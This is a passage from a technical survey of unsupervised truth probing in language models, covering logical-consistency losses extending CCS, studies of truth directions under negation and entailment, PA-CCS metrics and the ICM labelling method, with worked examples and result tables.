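3. Square the expression, add it up over all the groups of inputs, and combine the totals for the different relations with chosen weights.
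4. Ask whether anything else that is at least as natural for the model would also get a low loss. If so, add a relation that the intended concept satisfies and the rival doesn't.

For negation, the third step gives the CCS consistency loss. The recipe also covers relations that don't compare related inputs. For example, one can require a feature to be far from constant by adding its negative variance to the loss. A human label is also a relation, on a single input, so Hänni sees supervised and unsupervised probing as two ends of a spectrum. If a few relations are enough to find a concept, Hänni takes that as a sign that the concept is natural for the model.

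For truth, Hänni proposes going from negation to every inference rule of a logical system. The rule of modus ponens, which infers Q from P and "P implies Q", forbids the case in which P and the implication are true and Q is false. This suggests the equation

min{p(P), p(P implies Q), 1 − p(Q)} = 0.

The equation works when every value is 0 or 1, but Hänni is unsure how best to extend such rules to values in between. If P and the implication each have a probability of 0.9, then Q can have a probability of 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 split between a 0.1 chance that P is false and a 0.1 chance that the implication fails. The left-hand side of the equation is then 0.2, so the loss penalizes these probabilities even though they are coherent.

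"And" has the same problem. *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Kreinovich, 2016) discusses why different applications of that logic use different continuous versions of "and". If two statements have values of 0.9 and 0.7, taking the minimum gives 0.7, multiplying gives 0.63, and the Łukasiewicz version (add the values and subtract 1) gives 0.6. Probability theory allows any value from 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how much the two statements overlap. Hänni thinks the principled choice is to treat the values as probabilities.

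Some of the suggested experiments look for features other than truth, such as a game-playing model's estimate of how good a position is, the direction of gravity in a vision model, or conserved quantities like energy in a model trained to simulate physics. For truth, Hänni suggested starting with a small, curated set of sentences, for example "and" and "or" combinations of claims that a famous building's height lies between two values. The team had run none of the new experiments at the time, and Hänni warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

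### Probability rules as loss terms

The following table applies the recipe to some rules of probability. The loss terms are illustrations and don't come from a published probe. The last column gives their values for a probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to A, 0.7 to B, 0.8 to "A and B" and 0.9 to "A or B".

| Rule | Illustrative loss term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | [p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B)]² | (1.6 − 1.7)² = 0.01 |
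| "A and B" is no likelier than either part | max{0, p(A and B) − min[p(A), p(B)]}² | (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either part | max{0, max[p(A), p(B)] − p(A or B)}² | 0 |
| If A entails B, B is at least as likely as A | max{0, p(A) − p(B)}² | not applicable |
| Exactly one of A₁, ..., Aₖ is true | [p(A₁) + ... + p(Aₖ) − 1]² | not applicable |

Each of the four probabilities looks reasonable on its own, and CCS would accept them if each "No" half got the matching complement. But the sum is off by 0.1, and the conjunction is more probable than B, the less probable of its two parts.

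The first rule doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because replacing every probability p by 1 − p only reverses the sign of the difference inside the square. It is also satisfied by any feature whose value on a compound is the average of its values on the parts. For example, a topic feature that is 1 for science and 0 for geography might be 0.5 for both "A and B" and "A or B" when A is about science and B is about geography. The sum is then 1 on both sides. This feature violates the second rule because its value for "A and B", 0.5, is greater than its value for B, 0, so a loss needs the inequalities as well.

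Mutual exclusion can determine the sign without compound statements. If exactly one of three options is true, their probabilities add up to 1, but if the probe swaps true and false, they add up to 2. With only two options, as in negation, the total is 1 in both cases, so negation cannot determine the sign.

Rules for more than two options can also constrain the scale of the outputs. Hänni points out that the negation rule still holds if one stretches the probabilities symmetrically around 0.5. For example, a probe could output 0.2 for every statement with a probability of 1/3 and 0.8 for every statement with a probability of 2/3, and the outputs for a statement and its negation would still add up to 1. But its outputs for a die landing on "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and "5 or 6" would add up to 0.6 instead of 1, which violates the last rule in the table.

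In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) replace such separate terms with a single one. They call a set of probabilities coherent if some probability distribution over possible worlds produces all of them, and they measure incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set. If distance is defined as twice the sum of squared differences, the incoherence of the probabilities for a statement and its negation equals the CCS consistency loss. If the outputs are 0.9 for the statement and 0.2 for its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15, and CCS's averaged prediction is also 0.85.

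The nearest coherent set to the four probabilities in the table is 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9. Raising B by 0.05 and lowering the conjunction by 0.05 repairs both violations, and the loss is 0.01. The separate terms count the same mistake twice, giving 0.02.

The loss still has to push the probe toward confident probabilities, but the CCS confidence term was made for pairs of statements, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to larger groups. Hess and Levine offer several options, such as penalizing the entropy of the most spread-out distribution compatible with the nearest coherent probabilities. They also suggest that the incoherence term may be enough on its own if it uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Random noise in the probe's scores then produces an expected loss proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the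 probe assigns. This loss is smallest when p is near 0 or 1. For the same amount of noise, it is about a fifth as large at 0.95 as at 0.5.

### How many labellings survive

Farquhar and colleagues showed that with negation alone, any set of answers to the questions can have zero loss. This allows all 2⁴ = 16 labellings of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". Adding the constraints for "and" and "or" leaves only the four rows of the earlier truth table, because the labels of A and B determine the other two.

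The added constraints penalise probes that detect random words. If each of the four prompts ends in "Banana" or "Shed", chosen independently at random, a probe that detects the word gives a logically consistent labelling only a quarter of the time. Its average loss under the first rule in the table is 1, compared with 0 for a perfect truth probe.

The gap widens quickly with more statements. Ten basic statements form 45 pairs, and each pair gives one "and" compound and one "or" compound, which makes 100 statements in total. Negation alone allows 2¹⁰⁰ labellings and full logic allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the chance that a random labelling is logically consistent is about one in 10²⁷. The reduction can be much smaller. *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (2013) gives an example with four basic statements and one implication built from them, which leaves 16 possible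 worlds out of 32 labellings.

But the 1,024 remaining assignments include every possible set of answers to the ten basic questions. A probe can give any of these sets of answers, label the compounds using the usual truth tables, and satisfy every logical rule with perfect confidence, so its loss is zero. If the basic statements are logically independent, the rules only exclude answers to the compounds that are inconsistent with the basic answers.

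Using logically connected basic statements helps somewhat. Ten claims that a building is taller than 50 metres, 100 metres and so on up to 500 metres can be labelled true or false in 1,024 ways, but only 11 are consistent, because a building taller than 200 metres is also taller than 150. These 11 labellings correspond to different ranges for the building's height, and logic alone can't determine which is correct. Hänni notices a similar problem with finding a model's preferences. The expected value of any random variable satisfies the rules for rational preferences, so the rules don't single out the quantity the model actually prefers to have more of.

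Counting labellings is little help in determining which ones a model represents, though. A rival feature survives in practice only if its direction in the activations gives the right values on compound statements as well as basic ones. Computing whether both of two statements came with the word "Shed" is of little use to a model, but it may be useful to work out what follows from a popular misconception or from a character's beliefs, and such a set of beliefs can be as coherent as the truth. According to Hänni, the search works only if truth is roughly the most natural thing that satisfies the relations.

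Whether the rules can reject a feature also depends on how the compounds are built. If the experimenter adds the same random word to A, B and both of their compounds, a probe that detects the word labels all four statements true or all four false, and both labellings are logically consistent. The same happens with a probe that detects topic when A and B are both about science. Combining statements from different topics gives the rules a better chance of rejecting such features.

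### What researchers have tried since

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) later took up part of this programme, extending CCS from yes-no questions to rankings by expressing the properties of a ranking as logical constraints. Ordering four items involves six pairwise comparisons with 64 possible sets of answers, of which only 24 are consistent rankings. Reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, so the method still can't determine which end is the top.

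*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) builds on CCS by using the prior knowledge that two classes are mutually exclusive. It trains an ensemble of probes with information-theoretic losses and reports large improvements in binary classification. But with only two classes, this constraint is close to the negation rule that CCS already uses. The method also needs a separate pretraining step to break the symmetry between the classes.

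Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested whether imposing a probability rule on activations recovers better probabilities than those the model writes. They asked Gemma-2-9b 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5, and the same number about the complementary events. Without using the true probabilities, they trained an encoder to compress each final-layer activation into ten numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from them. When the sign of the first number was flipped, the decoder had to produce the activation for the complementary event instead. This makes the first number behave like log odds, which change sign when an event is replaced by its complement.

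The table shows the results on 480 new dice events. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of an event and its complement.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written by the model, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
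| Activations, with the complement rule | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Activations, without the complement rule | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The rule produced probabilities that were much more coherent than the ones the model wrote, but no more accurate, and simply rescaling the written answers made them about as coherent. Without the rule, the correlation with the true probabilities was almost as high. That comparison still depends partly on the rule, because Zhu and colleagues had to choose one of the ten numbers when they dropped it, and they took the one whose sign differed most consistently between complementary events.

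Zhu and colleagues note that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone who gives a fair coin a 10% chance of heads and a 90% chance of tails is coherent but wrong. Zhu and colleagues leave conjunctions to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether richer rules would help. Applying Hess and Levine's method to language models is also still a proposal, and they illustrate their calculations with the prediction of masked letters.

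### The cost of compounds

Obtaining the extra activations takes little compute, but it is harder to write compounds that the model processes as intended. In everyday English, "A or B" often suggests that only one of the two is true. If a model treats "or" this way, two true statements give a false disjunction, and the sum rule is off by 1 even though the probe has found truth. Phrases such as "at least one of these statements is true" are clearer but less like ordinary text. Hänni also worries that "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "supposing P, then Q" are hard to tell apart in natural language. For example, a writer might suppose that the present King of France is bald and conclude that he has no hair, without making clear which of the three is meant.

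Models may also handle some compounds better than others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, truth probes trained on simple statements transfer to both kinds of compound, but less well to disjunctions for three of the topics, including animal classes and chemical symbols. Entailment avoids some of these problems because it can connect two ordinary sentences. For example, Schouten and colleagues tested truth probes on premises and hypotheses whose logical relation was already known. Knowing that one sentence entails another doesn't require knowing whether either is true, but somebody still has to supply the relation.

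Normalization causes a less obvious problem. If A and B are unrelated and each is true half the time, "A and B" is true only a quarter of the time. If truth is coded as +1 and falsehood as −1, the conjunctions have a mean of −0.5. Centring them separately moves a false conjunction from −1 to −0.5, while false simple statements stay at −1 because their mean is already 0. A perfect truth direction would then give the conjunction of two false statements a higher score than either of its parts, and the loss would penalize that direction.

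One remedy is to normalize simple statements and compounds together, including both an "and" and an "or" compound for every pair. By the sum rule, each pair has as many true compounds as true simple statements, so balanced labels stay balanced. However, the activations for "Yes" may differ between long compounds and simple statements, and pooled normalization doesn't remove that difference.

Each additional rule also assumes more about the model. Hänni warns that the search finds something else if there are too few relations, and may look for a concept the model doesn't have if there are too many. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that we shouldn't in general expect a pre-trained model's credences to obey the probability rules, since it has learned only to model text. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which the probabilities models stated in their written answers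 violated both the complement rule and the conjunction rule, although their activations could still follow these rules more closely than their answers do.

One could instead train a model to be coherent. *Latent Coherence* describes one such proposal, LawZero's *Scientist AI*, whose training objective penalizes inconsistencies among the probabilities the model assigns to statements. The objective's only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that the training data support, so it doesn't rely on coherence alone.

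## Whether truth directions obey negation and logic

A loss that penalizes illogical outputs helps only if the model has a truth direction that behaves logically. Negation is the simplest rule to check. A researcher can train a probe on labeled affirmative statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun", and test whether it also correctly classifies negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Early probes failed this check, and researchers have since disagreed about whether the failure came from the probes or the models.

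### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this check on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, leaving out the test topic. For the last column of the table, they also trained on the plain statements from the test topic and negated statements from the other topic.

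| Test topic | Layer | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Scientific facts | fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Scientific facts | eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| Companies | last | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| Companies | fourth from last | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Companies | eighth from last | 74% | 43% | 60% |

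About half of the negated statements are true, so 37% accuracy is worse than guessing. This suggests that the probe often scores a sentence as if the "not" weren't there. But the answers aren't consistently reversed, because flipping all of them would give only 63% accuracy, well below the 82% for plain facts.

They also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation, instead of a question answered "Yes" and "No". The probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the fourth layer from the end, the average output was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation.

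Normalization should have prevented the probes from learning to detect negation. One likely reason it didn't is that the probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and equal means stop only linear classifiers from telling two classes apart, as the theorem behind LEACE shows. Detecting negation can't fully explain the low accuracy, though, because in the eighth layer from the end the probe had not learned to detect it and still got only 50.2% right.

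Training probes on both plain and negated statements works better when the statements are simple. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple claims, such as claims about where cities are. Linear probes trained on plain and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, while probes trained only on plain statements failed on negated ones.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that sees only the wording. When trained on "larger than" statements about numbers and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probes got 7% right for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. The wording classifier got 0%, which makes sense because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence but leaves almost all of its words unchanged. But after training on both kinds of comparison, the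 probes for both models got 97% on Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier.

### Two directions that look like one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why plain statements alone are not enough. They find two truth directions in the model's activations. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate each activation as

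activation ≈ topic mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | τ | p | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The salmon is a fish. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The salmon is not a fish. | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The giant anteater is a fish. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The giant anteater is not a fish. | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

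The last column shows whether the claim would be true without the "not". For plain statements it is identical to the column for t_G, so a probe trained only on plain statements can't separate t_G from t_P and learns a mixture of the two. This mixture is the affirmative truth direction, and how badly it fails on negated statements depends on how much t_P it contains.

Bürger and colleagues solved for t_G and t_P by least squares, using known labels τ and p for every training statement. Their classifier, TTPD, projects an activation onto t_G and onto a third direction, which separates plain from negated sentences, and applies logistic regression to the two projections. TTPD is therefore a supervised method, not a repair of CCS. In an instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0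 on negated ones. Five other models, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, had a similar pair of directions.

The table also shows that negating a statement flips the sign of its value along t_G but leaves its value along t_P unchanged. A loss that rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation can therefore favour t_G and reject t_P without labels, as long as t_G is strong enough to find. Finding it may be difficult in practice, because the two main truth-related components, which closely match t_G and t_P, together account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

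To test this, the researchers trained CCS on statements paired with their negations and compared it with TTPD, logistic regression (LR) and a mass-mean probe, which is difference in means plus a learned threshold. The lies in the table are answers LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play, for instance as an estate agent hiding a termite problem.

| Test | TTPD | LR | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on an unseen topic | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 84.8 ± 6.4% |
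| Role-play lies and honest answers | 93.8 ± 1.5% | 79 ± 8% | 90.5 ± 1.5% | 73 ± 12% |

CCS did far better here than the 50% to 57% that Levinstein and Herrmann got from the same kind of pairs. The newer study used a different model, a middle layer and mostly simpler statements, any of which could explain the difference. Results also varied widely between CCS runs, so training may not reliably find the right direction even when it exists and satisfies the constraint.

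A direction that the researchers trained on plain and negated statements also separated true from false "and" and "or" statements, and adding compound statements to the training data improved this only marginally. This is encouraging for anyone who wants truth to obey more of logic, but it also suggests that constraints on compounds would mostly recover t_G. Compounds do have some extra structure, because after the researchers removed both truth directions, training on conjunctions about cities still gave a direction that worked for compounds about other topics.

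A single axis may be too simple to represent both truth and falsehood. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a direction for "is true" with a separate direction for "is false" across 16 models. These directions aren't exact opposites, and they are less opposed for the probe that generalizes better. CCS has only one direction, so it must treat falsehood as the reverse of truth.

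### What a premise does to a conclusion

Entailment is harder to test than negation because a model processes sentences in context. If a premise and a conclusion appear in the same prompt, the probe's output may reflect how likely the conclusion is given the premise, rather than on its own. Schouten and colleagues measured this effect in their probes for Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b.

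Each prompt calls a premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then does the same with a hypothesis. In other versions, the researchers removed the premise, replaced it with an unrelated one or scrambled it into random characters. The premise effect is the change in the hypothesis's probability when an affirmed premise comes before it. They defined five error scores:

- SV measures premise effects in the wrong direction, such as a supporting premise that makes the hypothesis less likely.
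- E1 measures how much random characters change the probability.
- E2 measures how much an unrelated premise changes it.
- E3 measures how far a negated premise pushes the probability in the same direction as the affirmed premise.
- E4 measures the gap between the probabilities after the affirmed and the negated premise.

All the scores except SV are multiples of the premise effect, so an E1 of 1 means that gibberish has as much effect as a relevant premise. E3 should be low if the model accepts the premise's stated truth value. E4 should be low if the model ignores that stated value and relies on its own assessment of the premise. A model can't do both, so E3 and E4 can't both be zero.

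The next table gives results for Llama2-7b with probes trained on prompts that included premises. Each probability is an average over the hypotheses that the premise entails, except in the "no premise" column, which averages over all hypotheses. Reflection is the researchers' unsupervised variant of CCS.

| Dataset | Probe | Premise affirmed | Premise negated | No premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
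| EntailmentBank | Reflection | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| EntailmentBank | LR | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | Reflection | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SNLI | LR | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The probes respond sensibly to affirmed premises. Negating the premise removes most of its effect on the science questions in EntailmentBank, but very little on SNLI, where calling a picture's description incorrect lowers the reflection probe's average only from 0.82 to 0.79. It seems more likely that mentioning a scene makes related claims look true, whether the prompt affirms or denies it, than that the model is relying on its own assessment of the premise, since it has no access to the picture and so has little basis for one.

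The high values of E1 and E2 are just as much of a problem for a logical loss. Even for these probes, gibberish has more than half the effect of a real premise. For logistic regression trained without premises on EntailmentBank, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90. A loss that compares statements from different prompts would treat some of these irrelevant shifts as logical errors.

Instruction tuning changed which error was more common. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo depended more than those of the base model on whether the prompt affirmed or negated the premise. The researchers take this to mean that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

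They also tested whether the directions play a part in the model's inferences. In Llama2-13b, moving the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" made entailed hypotheses less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and contradicted hypotheses more probable. The probe's direction therefore has a causal role in the inference, though this doesn't show that the inference is logically sound.

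Context can also change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth vectors with and without context in four models. The vectors were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle layers. A constraint that links a bare statement to the same statement in context would therefore have little shared direction to use in the early layers.

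### Some models do better than others

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes probes' failures on negation mainly to the models. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of supervised probe on plain statements about six topics, then tested them on the same statements negated with "not". The table shows the number of topics on which they say the probes generalized.

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
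| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find a consistent direction when one exists. In terms of the two directions above, the affirmative truth direction gets closer to t_G as models improve.

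The trend is plausible, but the researchers count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that barely beats chance on negated statements counts the same as one that classifies them perfectly. Failing this test also doesn't prove that a model has no general truth direction. A probe trained only on plain statements may learn a mixture of directions that fails on negated ones even when a better direction is available, as Bürger and colleagues found with LLaMA3-8B.

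Whether a probe handles negation also depends on the layer, not only the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements without negation were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both. Someone who chose a layer by accuracy on statements without negation could easily choose one where the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

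To test compound statements, Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements together. Accuracy on "and" and "or" statements again tended to rise with the model's general ability. The largest model they tested has 70 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the strongest current models are fully consistent.

### Polarity-Aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) presents PA-CCS, a method that measures consistency without training a supervised truth probe. It uses pairs of one harmful and one safe statement. The two statements either differ by a negation (an antagonistic pair) or express opposing views in different words (a concurrent pair). Adding "Yes" and "No" to each statement gives four texts per pair.

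The researchers train an ordinary CCS probe on these texts and calculate two metrics from its outputs. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the outputs on the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Polar Consistency measures the distance from this pattern:

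PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The signs make PC negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. The ideal value is zero. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

The researchers illustrate the metrics with invented outputs, including these:

| Pattern | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
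|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement only | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

Neither metric is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect PC of 0, and only its CI of 0.5 reveals the problem. The researchers therefore also report how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements, which requires labeled statements.

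The control replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". For example, "Men should not show vulnerability" becomes "Men should ttt show vulnerability", while its safe partner, "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", stays the same. If the probe relied on the meaning of "not", its results should get worse after the replacement. "Not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so detecting the word wouldn't separate the two groups.

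In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching between types of statement pair changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. These comparisons include only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. About half of the layers in the larger models passed this threshold on the two main datasets, compared with 19% in the smaller ones.

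Sadiekh and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the metrics reflect real knowledge. It shows that "not" matters, but a nonsense string also makes a sentence strange, and other replacements, such as "moo" or a row of slashes, affected the metrics differently. A word like "clearly", which fits the grammar without reversing the meaning, would be a better control. One fine-tuned DeBERTa model showed a similar pattern with "ttt" and "not". The researchers call its representations robust, but I suspect its probe was responding to other words.

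PA-CCS diagnoses the CCS probe but doesn't repair it. The paper at one point describes the method as adding an explicit constraint to CCS, but the training loss is unchanged, and the paper says its goal isn't to improve probing performance. The metrics can't confirm that the probe has found truth, because a feature that tracks whether the answer approves of a harmful statement would get ideal scores even if the model didn't represent which statements are true.

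### Imposing logic on an illogical model

One could use the squared differences in PC as a loss to train the probe to be consistent across negation. This helps in models where t_G is strong, because the constraint steers the probe away from the affirmative truth direction and towards one that works on both affirmative and negated statements. If t_G is weak, the constraint can make the probe worse.

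Suppose truth has a strength of 0.5 along t_G and 2 along t_P, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a distractor of strength 1, such as a combination of topic and "not", flips sign perfectly between a statement and its negation. The last column of the table gives the ratio that RRC minimizes, which is lower for more consistent directions.

| Direction | Accuracy on plain statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Relative inconsistency |
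|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative truth | 98% | 3% | 1.8 |
| General truth, t_G | 69% | 69% | 0.8 |
| Distractor | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

The constraint rules out the affirmative truth direction, which classifies nearly all the plain statements correctly. It then selects the distractor over t_G, so the probe performs at chance on all statements. A user who needed answers only to plain statements would do much better without the constraint. The affirmative direction is the best choice even for negated statements if the user reverses its answer whenever the sentence contains "not", which raises its accuracy on them to 97%.

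A few labeled easy statements can reveal this problem in advance. One can train a supervised probe on plain statements at the chosen layer and test it on their negations. If the AUROC is near 0, the affirmative direction is reversed on negated statements, so a constraint would reject it. Training a second probe on plain and negated statements together then shows whether the layer also has a usable general direction.

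There is also a reason to leave some logical rules out of the loss. If a model represents both a statement and its negation as true, an accurate probe should give both a high score. Training the probe to score them consistently would hide the contradiction, and a rule used in training could no longer serve as an independent check on what the probe has found.

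## Requiring labels to predict one another

Logical rules connect only statements whose relation somebody already knows, and most true statements have no such relation. Logic doesn't link the boiling point of water to the capital of Canada, but people who get one right are more likely to get the other right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this looser connection in a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM).

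ICM labels statements with a pretrained model rather than a trained probe. The model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. ICM attaches the labels "True" and "False" to a set of unlabelled statements and searches for the labels that the model can best predict from one another. The user then puts the labelled statements into a prompt as examples, or fine-tunes the model on them, so that it labels new statements in the same way.

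### The score

To measure how predictable a label is, one gives the model a prompt that lists all the other statements with their labels and ends with the statement in question. The model's probability for the label as the next word is the label's predictability. Adding up the logarithms over the whole set gives

mutual predictability = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements),

where xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. The total is never above zero, and it is close to zero when every label is nearly certain given the rest.

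Labelling everything "True" can also make each label easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore add a logical check that counts contradictory pairs. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The combined score is

score = α · mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

They started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

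### An example with three statements

Suppose a model labels three claims about capitals "True" or "False". It gives a probability of 0.20 to the correct labelling and 0.10 to the labelling of someone who thinks the largest city is always the capital. It gives 0.50 to labelling all three claims "True", because lists of examples often repeat one label, and 0.04 to each of the other five labellings. These numbers are invented, and α is 1 to keep them simple.

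| Labelling | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Sydney is the capital of Australia | Toronto is the capital of Canada | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | False | False | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Largest city | False | True | True | −2.46 | 0 | −2.46 |
| All true | True | True | True | −0.34 | 1 | −1.34 |
| Arbitrary | True | False | True | −5.09 | 0 | −5.09 |

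With the other two labels in the correct row held at "False", the first can be "True", which gives the correct row and has a probability of 0.20, or "False", which labels all three claims false and has a probability of 0.04. The probability of "True" is therefore 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 0.83. Each of the other two labels also has a probability of 0.83 given the rest, and the logarithms of the three probabilities add up to about −0.55.

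The all-true labelling is the most predictable, but the contradiction between Canberra and Sydney lowers its score below that of the correct labelling. With α = 50, the contradiction would hardly matter, and the all-true labelling would score higher than the correct one (−17.8 against −27.3). Wen and colleagues had this problem in practice. Maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

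### The search

Trying every labelling is impossible for a few thousand statements. ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the other labels.
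4. If this contradicts an existing label, try all the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.

The last step, borrowed from simulated annealing, helps the search escape poor labellings early on. With the paper's settings, the search accepts a fall of 5 points about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps.

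Starting with random labels for every statement often trapped the search in a bad labelling, while starting with no labels left the model performing close to chance. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. This result is reassuring about sign ambiguity, because a labelling with "True" and "False" swapped throughout could also be mutually predictable. Unlike a CCS probe, though, a language model has learned what those words mean.

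### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. In Alpaca, a set of user requests with two responses each, it judges which response is more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judges which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning on each kind of label, except for CCS, which is a probe. Gold labels are the benchmark's reference answers, and the GPT-4o labels come from an OpenAI model.

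| Task | Gold labels | Human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

ICM comes within about a point of gold labels wherever the comparison is possible, and it beats human labels on Alpaca. The human baseline on Alpaca is fairly noisy, because each training label came from a single annotator, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. The blog task, where people got only 60% of the test pairs right, is a better example of a model outperforming people.

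The lead over CCS is 10 to 28 points, even though the CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs. Because fine-tuning changes the model and probing doesn't, we can't conclude from this lead that mutual predictability is a better criterion than the CCS loss.

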